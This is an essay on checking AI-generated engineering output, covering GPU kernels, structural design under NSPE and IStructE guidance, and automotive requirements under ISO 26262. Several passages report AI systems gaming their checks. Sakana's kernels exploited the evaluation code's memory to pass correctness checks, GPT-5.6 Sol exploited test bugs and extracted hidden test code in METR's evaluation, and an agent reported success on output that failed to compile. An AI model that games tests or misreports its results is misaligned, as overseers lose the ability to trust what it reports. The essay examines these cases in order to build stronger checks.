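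*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports Sakana's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, and up to five times faster than existing CUDA kernels. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix was about 57 times faster. Gains on complete AI models were often much smaller, such as 1.24 times for one image-recognition model and 1.4 times for another. Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. If a test leaves the correct answer in memory, a kernel can return it without calculating anything and appear both correct and extremely fast.

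Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could test them. Within two days of the paper's publication on 20 February 2025, the X user @main_horse had found a problem. Sakana credited this user in its statement of 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The company explained that the system had learned to exploit the way the evaluation code used memory, which let some kernels escape the correctness check, and had also found ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. As Halfacree reports, Sakana apologised, said that it had made the evaluation code more robust, and promised a revised paper. According to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*, Ha expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That would make the kernels at most twice as fast as PyTorch.

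In the September revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark for GPU kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the 88 tasks they considered compromised. These figures come from a new run, so they don't show how many of the February kernels were faulty, but they give a more realistic idea of what this kind of search achieves.

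Two of the compromised tasks show that a kernel can get an inflated score even when its output is right. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version used for comparison performed a full matrix multiplication, mostly by zero. The new kernel multiplied each row by one number and ran 51 times faster. The kernel was valid, but the PyTorch code was needlessly slow. The same operation had produced one of the largest gains in February.

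The other task was a long calculation that ended by applying softmax to a single number. Softmax divides the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials, so for a single number it always gives 1, whatever the earlier calculation produced. The kernel used this constant and ran 124 times faster. Its code still contains the long calculation but never uses the answer, so a person skimming it could easily think the output depends on that calculation.

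Lange and colleagues also excluded tasks whose correct outputs were all between −0.01 and 0.01. If a checker accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero will pass such a task.

### Why a stronger search finds more faults in a checker

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the checker. If one candidate in 10,000 does so, an engineer who tries ten has about a 0.1% chance of coming across such a design. A search that tries 10,000 has a 63% chance, and one that tries 50,000 has a 99.3% chance.

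The search also selects for incorrect kernels that pass the checker. A kernel that skips the calculation will usually run faster than any kernel that performs it, so a single one that passes will usually rank above thousands of correct ones. A checker can therefore judge 99.99% of candidates correctly and still let an incorrect kernel win.

In practice the odds are worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a language model's edits are based on how test programs are usually built and which earlier candidates scored well, rather than made at random. In Sakana's later system, each prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the checks, sorted from slowest to fastest. If the fastest one passed by exploiting the checker, the prompt presents it as the best example to follow.

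Random measurement error causes a milder version of the same effect. Suppose 1,000 kernels are equally fast, and the timing of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the kernel with the best timing will appear about 6.5% faster than it really is. Timing that kernel again removes this bias. Repeating the test doesn't help when the checker is faulty, because the kernel will benefit from the same fault again.

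### Checks that are harder to exploit

A basic precaution is to limit what the search can change. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), AI agents can edit only the kernel. The test program, data and reference version stay fixed, and a faster kernel counts only if it passes every correctness check. Google restricted the search further in two other uses of AlphaEvolve. In one, AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, but it could change only the ranking of machines that the scheduler had already found suitable. In the other, it looked for a rule for dividing a matrix multiplication into smaller blocks. A bad proposal in either case might waste time, but it would not put a job on an unsuitable machine or change the mathematical operation.

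Held-out tests, which the search never uses, can reveal that a program works well only on the cases used to develop it. For the matrix rule, Novikov and colleagues collected the input sizes that users needed and kept half for the final evaluation. The new rule made the kernels 23% faster on average. Lange and colleagues found that some of their kernels lost speed on input sizes that the search had not used, although kernels for a more complex task kept their advantage. Held-out tests are less useful against faults in the test program, such as leaving the correct answer in memory, because they can have the same fault.

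A separately built second checker can catch that kind of fault. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a lower upper limit on ω, a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve edited an optimisation program that took about five hours to run and calculated with rounded decimals. A tiny rounding error could have produced a false record, so the researchers converted the final solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction that could not help the result. This second check rules out rounding errors, but it uses the same mathematical constraints as the search and would not reveal a mistake in them.

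The second checker can also be very simple. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* uses the Nvidia H100 GPU's specifications to calculate the shortest time an operation could take. The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion calculations per second, so an operation that needs 137 billion must take at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, either it skipped some of the work or the measurement is wrong. This check does not depend on the test program's code, but it catches only the most extreme results.

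Language models make weaker second checkers. Lange and colleagues trained three model-based reviewers to detect faulty kernels before testing them on a GPU. The reviewers were right about 82% of the time on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on numerical errors, where guessing would give about 50%. They raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for one class of operations, which saves GPU time. But a reviewer that is wrong about a quarter of numerical errors cannot justify accepting a kernel, and it may share blind spots with the models that wrote the code. (People who review AI-written code have difficulties of their own.)

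Measurement on real hardware helps if it covers the work the program is supposed to do. After Google introduced its new scheduling rule, measurements across its data centres confirmed the simulator's prediction and showed that the rule recovered 0.7% of its computing resources on average. Sakana also ran its kernels on real GPUs, but timing alone could not show that a kernel had skipped its task. Circuit designers need most of their evidence before manufacture, because a fault in a finished chip may be permanent, whereas a faulty kernel can be replaced in minutes.

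### Cheating in a 2026 evaluation

The problem has persisted as AI models have improved. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts a result as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On METR's standard setup, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

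The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

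METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate can vary. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

Held-out tests kept in a separate file may not stay hidden, because a model that can run code may be able to find them. The tests therefore need to be on a system that the model cannot reach. A low rate of detected cheating is also hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection. An engineer who removes every candidate that a checker catches cheating has the same difficulty, since any remaining cheats are ones that the checker cannot detect.

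## Building and infrastructure plans drafted by software

Nobody can test a building plan as thoroughly as a circuit design, where engineers can sometimes prove that two circuits agree on every permitted input. People check a plan mostly through calculations and by reading the drawings, and a qualified engineer then takes responsibility for the result. Structural engineers have used analysis and drafting software for decades, so there is a record of how these checks fail. Language models now draft parts of reports and plans, and professional bodies have begun to set out what an engineer must do before signing them.

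### Errors with ordinary design software

Much of the record comes from CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a UK scheme through which people in the building industry report safety problems in confidence. CROSS publishes the reports without names, along with comments from an expert panel. Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, puts the number of reports at more than 1,000 over twenty years. People choose what to report, so the reports show how errors happen but not how often.

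CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab* describes a large house in which the walls on two floors did not line up, so a concrete slab had to carry a load-bearing blockwork wall. To save time, the designer modelled the blockwork as a thin concrete wall in a 3D finite element program, then exported the slab to a 2D program to work out the reinforcement. The 2D program treated the wall as a very stiff beam, as deep as the wall was high, that helped to support the slab. Blockwork can't do this, because its mortar joints open when the wall bends.

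The effect can be very large because bending stiffness grows with the cube of depth. For example, a concrete wall 2.5 m high and 100 mm thick is 100 times as stiff as a metre-wide strip of slab 250 mm thick. If the two simply bend together, the calculation assigns the wall 99% of the load they share. In the house, the builders had put in only about half the necessary reinforcement before the wall cracked badly and someone found the modelling error. Workers propped the slab, then took down ceilings and rerouted services to fit a heavy steel beam under the wall.

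Livesey lists four missing checks. Nobody reviewed the modelling concept or the results, verified the output with a basic hand calculation, or reviewed the model independently, and no experienced engineer looked over the final drawings. A hand calculation can be quite rough and still expose an error of this size. Suppose a metre-wide strip of slab spans 5 m and carries 32 kN per metre, including its share of the wall. Treated as a simple beam, it has to resist a bending moment of

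*M* = *wL*²/8 = 32 × 5²/8 = 100 kNm

The steel needed is roughly *M* ÷ (435 × 0.9*d*), where 435 MPa is the usual design strength of the steel and *d* is its depth in the slab. If *d* is 210 mm, this gives about 1,200 mm², or one 16 mm bar every 165 mm. If the program's output shows a bar every 330 mm, which is half the steel needed, either the program or the engineer has made a mistake. The CROSS panel adds that a quick look at the stresses in the modelled wall would have shown values unsuitable for masonry.

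CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* describes the same kind of mistake, found by an engineer checking a model of another building. Some programs let the designer disconnect the wall from the slab along its edge but leave the corners attached, and the engineer feared that many of the people who routinely build such models could not get this right. The panel advises entering masonry walls only as loads, except in unusual cases. This is less convenient but tends to err on the safe side.

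A long calculation can also omit the most important check. In CROSS's *Unqualified engineer’s unsafe computer-aided design of a retaining wall*, a surveyor asked a chartered engineer to check a design for retaining walls 1.2 m high. The file contained more than 40 pages of computer output, but the designer had miscalculated the bending moment and had not shown that the walls would stay upright. The engineer concluded that the walls could overturn and that the owner would need to demolish them and build something much heavier.

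The missing equilibrium check takes only a few lines. Suppose the soil weighs 18 kN per cubic metre and pushes sideways with a third of its vertical pressure. On each metre of a wall of height *h*, the force is ⅓ × 18 × *h*²/2, acting a third of the way up. For a 1.2 m wall, the force is 4.3 kN at a height of 0.4 m, which gives a tipping moment of 1.7 kNm. A plain brick wall 215 mm thick weighs about 5.2 kN per metre, which provides a resisting moment of only 0.55 kNm, so it would fall over unless something else held it. The tipping moment grows with the cube of the height, which is why the CROSS panel warns that an increase from 1.1 to 1.2 m adds 30% to it.

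This design had a checker, but the reporting engineer found that neither the designer nor the checker had any connection with the UK's institutions of structural and civil engineers. A checker adds little protection if they know no more about retaining walls than the designer does.

Errors can also enter through the drawings. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes an eight-storey building for which software generated drawings from a 3D model. The drawings left out several columns, and the error went through to construction. Nobody had checked the drawings closely enough against the structural design, for example by tracing the load down from the roof through each floor to see what supported it.

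Sometimes the software is wrong. ICE also describes a building control officer who noticed the same calculation error in one submission after another and traced it to a flaw in the design program. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes an engineer who found wrong data for a steel section in a program's database. A hand calculation using properties from the same database would repeat the mistake, so the figures need to come from another source, such as the manufacturer's tables.

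None of these reports involves AI, and no published CROSS report appears to identify AI as a cause. ICE's selection, which has one report for each year from 2007 to 2026, doesn't include any that do. This is only weak evidence that AI drafts are safe. Defects in buildings can take years to show, and a reporter who finds one may not know which tool produced the design. A language model can also produce 40 convincing pages in a few minutes for someone who understands as little about retaining walls as that designer did.

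### NSPE's Case 24-2

The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes advisory opinions on hypothetical cases. One of the new cases announced in September 2025 in NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2). In it, "Engineer A" is an experienced environmental engineer who has strong technical skills but is less confident in writing. Engineer B, a mentor who used to review A's drafts, has recently retired.

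A client has hired Engineer A to write a report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of data from a site that A has monitored for over a year. Engineer A must also produce plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A uses AI tools for both jobs, including drafting software that is new to the market and that A has never used.

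A checks the AI-drafted report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases to make sure the text isn't copied. A reviews the plans only briefly and makes some adjustments for the site. The client finds the report satisfactory, although it reads as if two people had written it. In the plans, the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing key safety features that local regulations require.

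The board reaches three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. A was competent and verified the text, but did not get permission to share the client's private information and did not document the necessary technical citations.
2. Using AI drafting tools for the plans was not unethical in itself. A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans and giving them to the client.
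3. A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it. The board still encourages engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

### Whether a final review is enough

The board is surely right that A should have checked the plans more carefully, but it infers this partly from the errors the client found. A cursory review would have been just as risky even if the plans had been correct, and an engineer needs to know how much checking is enough before anyone finds an error. The board requires at least as much scrutiny as for human work. It also compares AI to an engineering intern, for whom the engineer should set guidelines and constraints in advance, then question and understand the proposed solution before accepting it.

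NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017), last revised in 2019, goes further. It requires the engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing documents afterwards, without involvement in the design, does not count. The board quotes this definition of responsible charge against A, but it is hard to see how it separates the plans from the report. In both jobs, A gathered the information, entered it into the software and reviewed the output. The main difference was how thorough the review was, and under NSPE's definition even a thorough review isn't enough without earlier involvement.

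A was involved in the groundwater analysis from the beginning, through the monitoring work and several rounds of prompts, but less involved in the section on the contaminant's manufacture and use, which the client found exceptionally polished. A could also claim some involvement in the plans, because A had worked at the site for over a year and supplied the information for them.

A better test is who made the engineering decisions. The AI-drafted report was mostly a collection of facts, which A could check one at a time against published sources. The plans, however, contained decisions about layout, dimensions and safety features. If A had made those decisions and used the software only to draw them, A would have met the definition. The board does not explicitly draw this distinction, but the distinction fits its conclusions better than a rule about how long the review should take.

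It also shows the limits of the board's precedents. In a 1990 case, the board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design software if the documents were prepared by them or by people under their direction and control. An engineer using such software generally decides what to draw, but an AI drafting tool can also determine what the plans include, so it can omit a guard rail or a shut-off valve without anyone having decided to. In a 1998 case, an engineer used a CD-ROM advertised as letting people with no experience design a highway. The board found this unethical and said that technology must not replace engineering judgment. Unlike that engineer, A was competent, but the tool still replaced some of A's judgment in the plans.

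The comparison with an intern also has limits. An engineer can ask an intern halfway through a job why a pipe runs where it does, and the intern may ask questions too. The board itself says that AI can't replicate the critical discussion and mentoring that responsible charge involves. To supervise an AI drafting tool in a similar way, A would have had to work in stages, for instance by fixing the main dimensions and safety features before generating a layout, then checking the layout before asking for detailed specifications. Working in stages reduces the time saved.

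The board acknowledges that Engineer A worked without Engineer B's help, but it doesn't require A to find another reviewer in any of its conclusions. In effect, the client became the independent check. This client noticed the missing safety features, but many clients hire an engineer because they can't judge a design's safety themselves.

### Disclosure and liability

The board contradicts itself on disclosure. In its discussion, it says that AI fundamentally shaped the report and the plans, and that this warranted disclosure under the section of NSPE's code that requires engineers to give credit where it is due. In its third conclusion, it says that A had no obligation to disclose, because AI is comparable to other design software, which engineers normally use without telling the client, and no universal guideline requires disclosure. But the credit section is mandatory, so A had to disclose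 if it covers AI, and if it covers only people, it gives no reason to disclose at all.

The client's need to check the work is a better basis for the duty to disclose AI use than credit is, because an AI tool has no reputation or income to protect. A client who knows that software drafted the plans can ask how the engineer checked them and who else looked at them.

The first conclusion also undermines the third. A should have asked permission before entering the client's private information into the AI software, and asking would be difficult without mentioning the AI. The duty of confidentiality therefore already requires some disclosure in practice for any tool that sends client data outside the firm.

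The board's reasoning on confidentiality has a technical weakness, however, because it treats entering data into an "open-source interface" as much the same as making the data public. Open source means that anyone can read and reuse a program's code, and an engineer can often run such a program on an office computer without sending data anywhere. *Calculation models*, guidance on language models from the UK's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), classifies tools by where the data goes. It advises engineers not to put confidential information into public web-based models, and to check the vendor agreement for models built into design software, because many of these still process data externally. Models hosted entirely within the firm are the safest.

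Clients may use their contracts to settle whether firms must disclose AI use. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, draws on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, public clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. Most of the public clients cared little whether a firm used AI as long as the work was right. But a couple of interviewees had seen infrastructure owners add contract terms on acceptable AI use, confidentiality, disclosure or prior approval. Under the board's third conclusion, such a term would create an obligation to disclose. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* tells engineers always to be upfront with clients about what they use AI for, not only when a contract requires it.

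Under all of this guidance, the engineer remains responsible for errors. The Construction Index's *Building confidence in AI* warns UK firms that "the computer told us to do it" will be no defence in court. The lawyers and insurers interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute said that an engineer is liable when they rely on a wrong output without taking reasonable care. The legal test is the standard of care, meaning the skill and diligence of a reasonably prudent professional in similar circumstances. It applies whatever tool produced the drawing, and it may change as tools improve. The institute suggests that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use AI to help review a design.

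Insurance and contracts have not kept up with the use of AI in construction. Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026), in *AI Risks Leave Construction Contracts, Coverage Misaligned*, write that AI already does substantive project work, often before anyone has asked how this affects liability. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, reports that insurers are examining how design firms use AI, and advises firms to check their policies for exclusions that affect AI-assisted services. A firm that misses such an exclusion could be fully responsible for an AI-assisted design and have no cover for it.

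NSPE holds that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This policy isn't law, so for now an engineer who seals a faulty plan can't rely on the software developer to share the blame.

### What evidence of checking the guidance asks for

IStructE gives the most detailed instructions for calculations. It advises engineers to treat a language model like an inexperienced junior who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. The engineer asks for one step at a time, such as the formula for a beam's bending resistance, and tells the model to give the clause and equation numbers from the design code, which leaves references that another engineer can follow. The engineer then checks that the equation is in the code and works through the calculation personally.

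The warning against using language models for calculations may become outdated. IStructE supports it with an answer ChatGPT gave in 2025 about the reliability of language models. ChatGPT was running GPT-4, which was already an old model. Newer systems can write and run software to do the arithmetic, but they can still use the wrong equation, so checking each equation against the design code is still useful.

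IStructE is stricter about independent checks. It says that language models cannot currently serve as independent checkers, and that a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check the work and accept responsibility for it. For Category 2 and 3 checks, the more demanding levels in the UK's manual for designing major roads and bridges, it also says that the designer must record which language model contributed to the design, and that the checker should not use the same model or any tool built on it. Many companies' own AI tools are commercial models under another name, so a designer and a checker could use the same model without realising it.

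This rule removes an obvious source of shared errors, but different developers train their models on much of the same public text. Two models may therefore misread the same clause, just as programmers working separately made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The human checker is still the more important safeguard. IStructE is also concerned about where future checkers will come from, and suggests that the most junior engineers not use AI tools until they have shown that they understand the process themselves.

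US licensing bodies focus on responsible charge. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, requires any licensee who uses AI to keep responsible charge over every aspect of the work. NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, has a position statement on responsible AI use. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026 but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). The licensing officials in the ACEC study expect an engineer to be involved throughout the work and to know enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently before certifying it. An engineer would need dated sketches, instructions or design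 decisions to demonstrate this, since a signature on the finished plans shows only who accepted them.

The ACEC Research Institute recommends that engineering firms record engineering judgment rather than every exchange with an AI tool. A firm should be able to explain how AI contributed, how engineers reviewed the output, which assumptions they accepted or rejected, and how they reached the final decision. In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) similarly argues that machine learning leaves structural engineers' obligations unchanged but affects how they can document their judgment. The institute chose its interviewees for their experience and does not claim that their views are typical of the profession. It also discloses using AI tools in analysing the research and drafting the report.

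Legal 500's guide recommends that architects keep a more specific record, listing each important AI contribution, who tested it, how, against what source, and what they found. The aim is to prevent cases like the guide's example, in which a language model cites a fire-resistance rule that doesn't exist in the local building code, because the model has mixed the code with another area's amendments. Nobody is assigned to look up the rule, and the architect seals the documents after reading only the conclusion. The guide accepts that a missing record doesn't prove that nobody checked, and that keeping one doesn't prove the architect met the standard of care.

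Engineer A's plans provide a simple test of this advice:

| Guidance | What A would need to show | Would this reveal the missing safety features? |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Responsible charge over every aspect of the plans | Yes, if A chose the safety features before the software drew the plans |
| IStructE | A check by another qualified engineer and, for the more demanding categories, a record of the language model used | Probably, if the checker started from the regulations |
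| ACEC Research Institute | How A reviewed the output and reached the main decisions | Not necessarily, because A never made a decision to leave them out |
| Legal 500 | The test, source, checker and result for each important AI contribution | Not necessarily, because a missing feature is not a contribution |

Records of the AI's output work well for catching errors that are visible in the draft, such as a wrong dimension or an invented clause. They work less well for omissions, which were the more dangerous fault in A's plans. To find omissions, an engineer has to list the safety features that local regulations require, preferably before seeing the draft, and then look for each one in the plans. If the engineer writes the drawing number beside each feature, the client or a later investigator could also use the list to check the plans.

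## Language models in an automotive development process

A car manufacturer gives its supplier a list of requirements before design begins, and the supplier's engineers check their design against it. The list can run to hundreds of pages and is revised repeatedly. After each revision, engineers have to find what changed, work out how it affects the existing design, update the design and test it again. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use language models for all of these steps. Cheng works at the University of Oldenburg and the other three authors at the German branch of DENSO, a car parts supplier. They write that parts of the system are already in industrial use and save substantial time, but they give no figures.

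Cheng and colleagues first asked a language model to do three jobs in a single call: summarise a section of the new document, find the matching sections in the old one, and list the changes. The model invented content and skipped instructions, and rewording the prompt to fix one problem tended to cause another. Larger models helped but never eliminated the errors. The researchers therefore divided the work into small tasks with defined inputs and outputs, and used ordinary programs for every task those programs could do reliably. For the remaining tasks, they sometimes run several language models and combine the answers, and they check each answer against conditions that any correct answer must meet.

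### Comparing two versions of the requirements

Software first splits both versions of the document into sections and stores them. For each section of the new version, a language model summarises the text without paraphrasing it and picks out the old sections that cover the same matter. The model returns only the section numbers and an ordinary program fetches the text, so the model cannot misquote an old section at this step. A language model then compares the texts and lists the changes. It must describe each change and quote the exact words from both versions, or state that the old or new version has no such text. Engineers can also have it look for one kind of change at a time, such as a "shall" that has become a "may", or a different tolerance.

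Customer documents are confidential, so Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the method on two versions, each about 150 pages long, of Automotive SPICE, a public standard for assessing how companies develop car systems. They measured only how well the system finds the matching old sections, using an answer key that engineers had revised. Working section by section clearly outperformed the single large prompt. Combining the choices of three open models raised recall, the share of matching sections found, to 0.79. After a program filtered out doubtful matches, precision, the share of selected sections that were relevant, rose to 0.87, while recall fell slightly.

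The best version still misses about one matching section in five. When that happens, the model compares the new text with the wrong old text or with none, and may report an old requirement as new or overlook a limit that the customer has relaxed. Because the comparison starts from the sections of the new version, it may also miss a section that the customer has deleted entirely. Cheng and colleagues don't describe a separate search for deleted sections, but an ordinary program could list every old section that has no match.

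The three models probably overlook many of the same sections. If their errors were independent, each model would have to miss about 59% alone for all three to miss 21% together. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models and found substantially correlated errors (cited in Tan, 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*). The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

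The program that filters the matches compares vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words. A correct match should usually resemble the new section more than randomly chosen old sections do, so the filter acts when at least 30% of the random sections resemble the new section more than the match does. A similar check gives a warning if a supposedly new requirement shares much of its wording with the old section. These checks can catch a badly wrong match, but they can miss a change from "shall" to "may" because the vocabulary stays almost the same. Another check uses natural language inference, a technique for judging whether one text follows from another, to look for contradictions between the quoted words and the description of the change. An engineer still has to judge whether the description is right, whether the change affects safety, and whether the list is complete.

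### Updating the design in small steps

The next step changes the system model, a description of the components and how they connect. Cheng and colleagues write it in SysML v2, a modelling language that a computer can compile, and use a simplified automatic emergency braking system as their example. A language model proposes a small update for one requirement change at a time. A program then compiles the model and runs further checks, such as whether two components send values to the same input. If an update fails, engineers know which requirement change it came from.

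Sometimes the final output failed even though the intermediate checks had passed and the AI agent had reported success. One model repeatedly replaced the "::" in a line of code with ".", which stopped the whole file from compiling. The system now keeps the last version that passed the checks and returns to it when the final output fails. It also keeps the failure visible, which matters because the saved version may lack the latest requirement change.

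Cheng and colleagues don't report how many updates compiled or how many were correct. Successful compilation is also weak evidence of safety. For example, if the customer raises the top speed for emergency braking from 60 to 80 km/h, the update changes one number and compiles. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it increases by about 78%, and an engineer has to check whether the radar can detect obstacles that far ahead.

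### Generating tests from the model

For each change, the system generates inputs to apply to the design and a formal statement of how the design must respond. Every variable in that statement must refer to a specific port, state or attribute in the system model. For example, if a requirement mentions speed, the test must name the port that carries it. Tests vary the new limit while holding other conditions fixed, and later tests combine accumulated changes. If one change adds rain to the permitted conditions and another narrows the speed range, the tests need to cover both together.

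A program can confirm that each port exists and that every requirement change has a test, but a person has to decide whether each is the right port and whether the expected response is what the customer wants. Cheng and colleagues give no results for this step either, and note that some requirements may still need tests on real hardware or in a vehicle.

### When a design and its test share a mistake

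Suppose the customer writes that emergency braking must be available "at approach speeds up to 60 km/h". The customer means the speed at which the car is closing in on the obstacle. A language model takes it to mean the car's own speed and uses that reading in both the design and the tests:

| Situation | Car's own speed | Closing speed | Does the customer require braking? | Does the design brake? | Generated test |
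|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | Yes | Yes | Expects braking, passes |
| Stationary car ahead | 70 km/h | 70 km/h | No | No | Expects no braking, passes |
| Truck ahead moving at 50 km/h | 100 km/h | 50 km/h | Yes | No | Expects no braking, passes |

The two speeds are equal when the obstacle is stationary, so even a track test with a parked car would not reveal the mistake. In the third case, the test passes even though the car runs into the truck. A formal proof would succeed too, as it can when one model writes both a circuit and its specification. Tan distinguishes between whether a checker correctly applies the formal version of a requirement and whether that version captures what the requirement meant. The compiler and the tests help only with the first question.

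The explicit links make this mistake easier to find, because one line connects "approach speed" to the port for the car's own speed. An engineer who knows what the customer meant can spot the mistake there, but has to read that line among many correct ones.

Experiments on ordinary software show that this kind of shared error is common. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write Python programs for tasks from three standard benchmarks. For each task, they selected the faulty program that was hardest to catch, excluding any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking a model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

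The low rates partly reflect the choice of difficult faults, and short Python programs are very different from a braking system. But the comparison between 14% and 25% is relevant to the automotive pipeline, which needs the updated design to link each test to a port. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) draws on earlier work by Huang and colleagues to describe the likely cause: a language model given faulty code may treat the faulty behaviour as intended and write a test that requires it.

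It would therefore be safer to generate the expected results from the customer's text first and link them to the design afterwards. This solves only part of the problem, because the model can misread the same sentence twice. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that deriving expected results from the written specification improved fault detection but still didn't produce reliable tests. For changes that affect safety, an engineer could write down a few expected results before looking at the design. An engineer who thought of the slower truck would then find the error in the table.

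### Tool qualification under ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has rules for deciding how far a project can trust its software tools. The rules apply to each use of a tool, so the same tool can get different ratings for different jobs.

The first rating is tool impact (TI). *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, reduces it to whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or cause someone to miss one. If neither could happen, the use is rated TI1. Otherwise it is TI2. Most tools are TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*.

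The second rating is tool error detection (TD), the confidence that something in the process will prevent or detect the tool's errors. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* gives the scale as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else. Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 always gives TCL1. With TI2, the TCL has the same number as the TD, so TD3 gives TCL3.

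A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, but one at TCL2 or TCL3 must be qualified, for example through extensive tests (Validas, *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*). The choice of qualification methods also depends on the ASIL, the grade that sets how rigorous the safety work must be.

Wildmoser and colleagues, writing about the 2011 edition, give the example of a program that compresses files for release. The program could corrupt a file, so its impact is TI2. But if engineers unpack the archive and use a second program to compare every file with the original, they will detect the corruption. The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose a supplier is moving its braking software to a new processor and uses a language model to translate an old function into another programming language. The function takes eight yes-or-no signals, such as whether the radar is working, and decides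 whether emergency braking may act. It stores nothing between calls, so its answer depends only on the current signals, which have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations.

At first, an engineer reads the translation and runs 20 randomly chosen combinations. If the translation is wrong for just one combination, these tests have a 92% chance of missing it. The supplier can't justify much confidence in detecting errors, so it assigns TD3. It then adds a program that runs the old and new functions on all 256 combinations and blocks the release if any answer differs. The language model is exactly as error-prone as before, but a wrong answer can no longer get through unnoticed:

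| Use of the language model | Later check | TI | TD | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates the old function | An engineer reads it and runs 20 tests | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Translates the old function | A program compares all 256 answers with those of the old function | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Writes a new function from the customer's text | An engineer reads it and runs tests written by the same model | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

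The third use returns to TCL3 because there is no old function to compare with. In the second use, the supplier depends on the comparison program. That program could fail to report a fault, so it also has a tool impact of TI2. It is short and gives the same result every time, and engineers can test it by planting errors in the translated function to see if it finds them. They also need to check the translated function's running time, because the program compares only answers.

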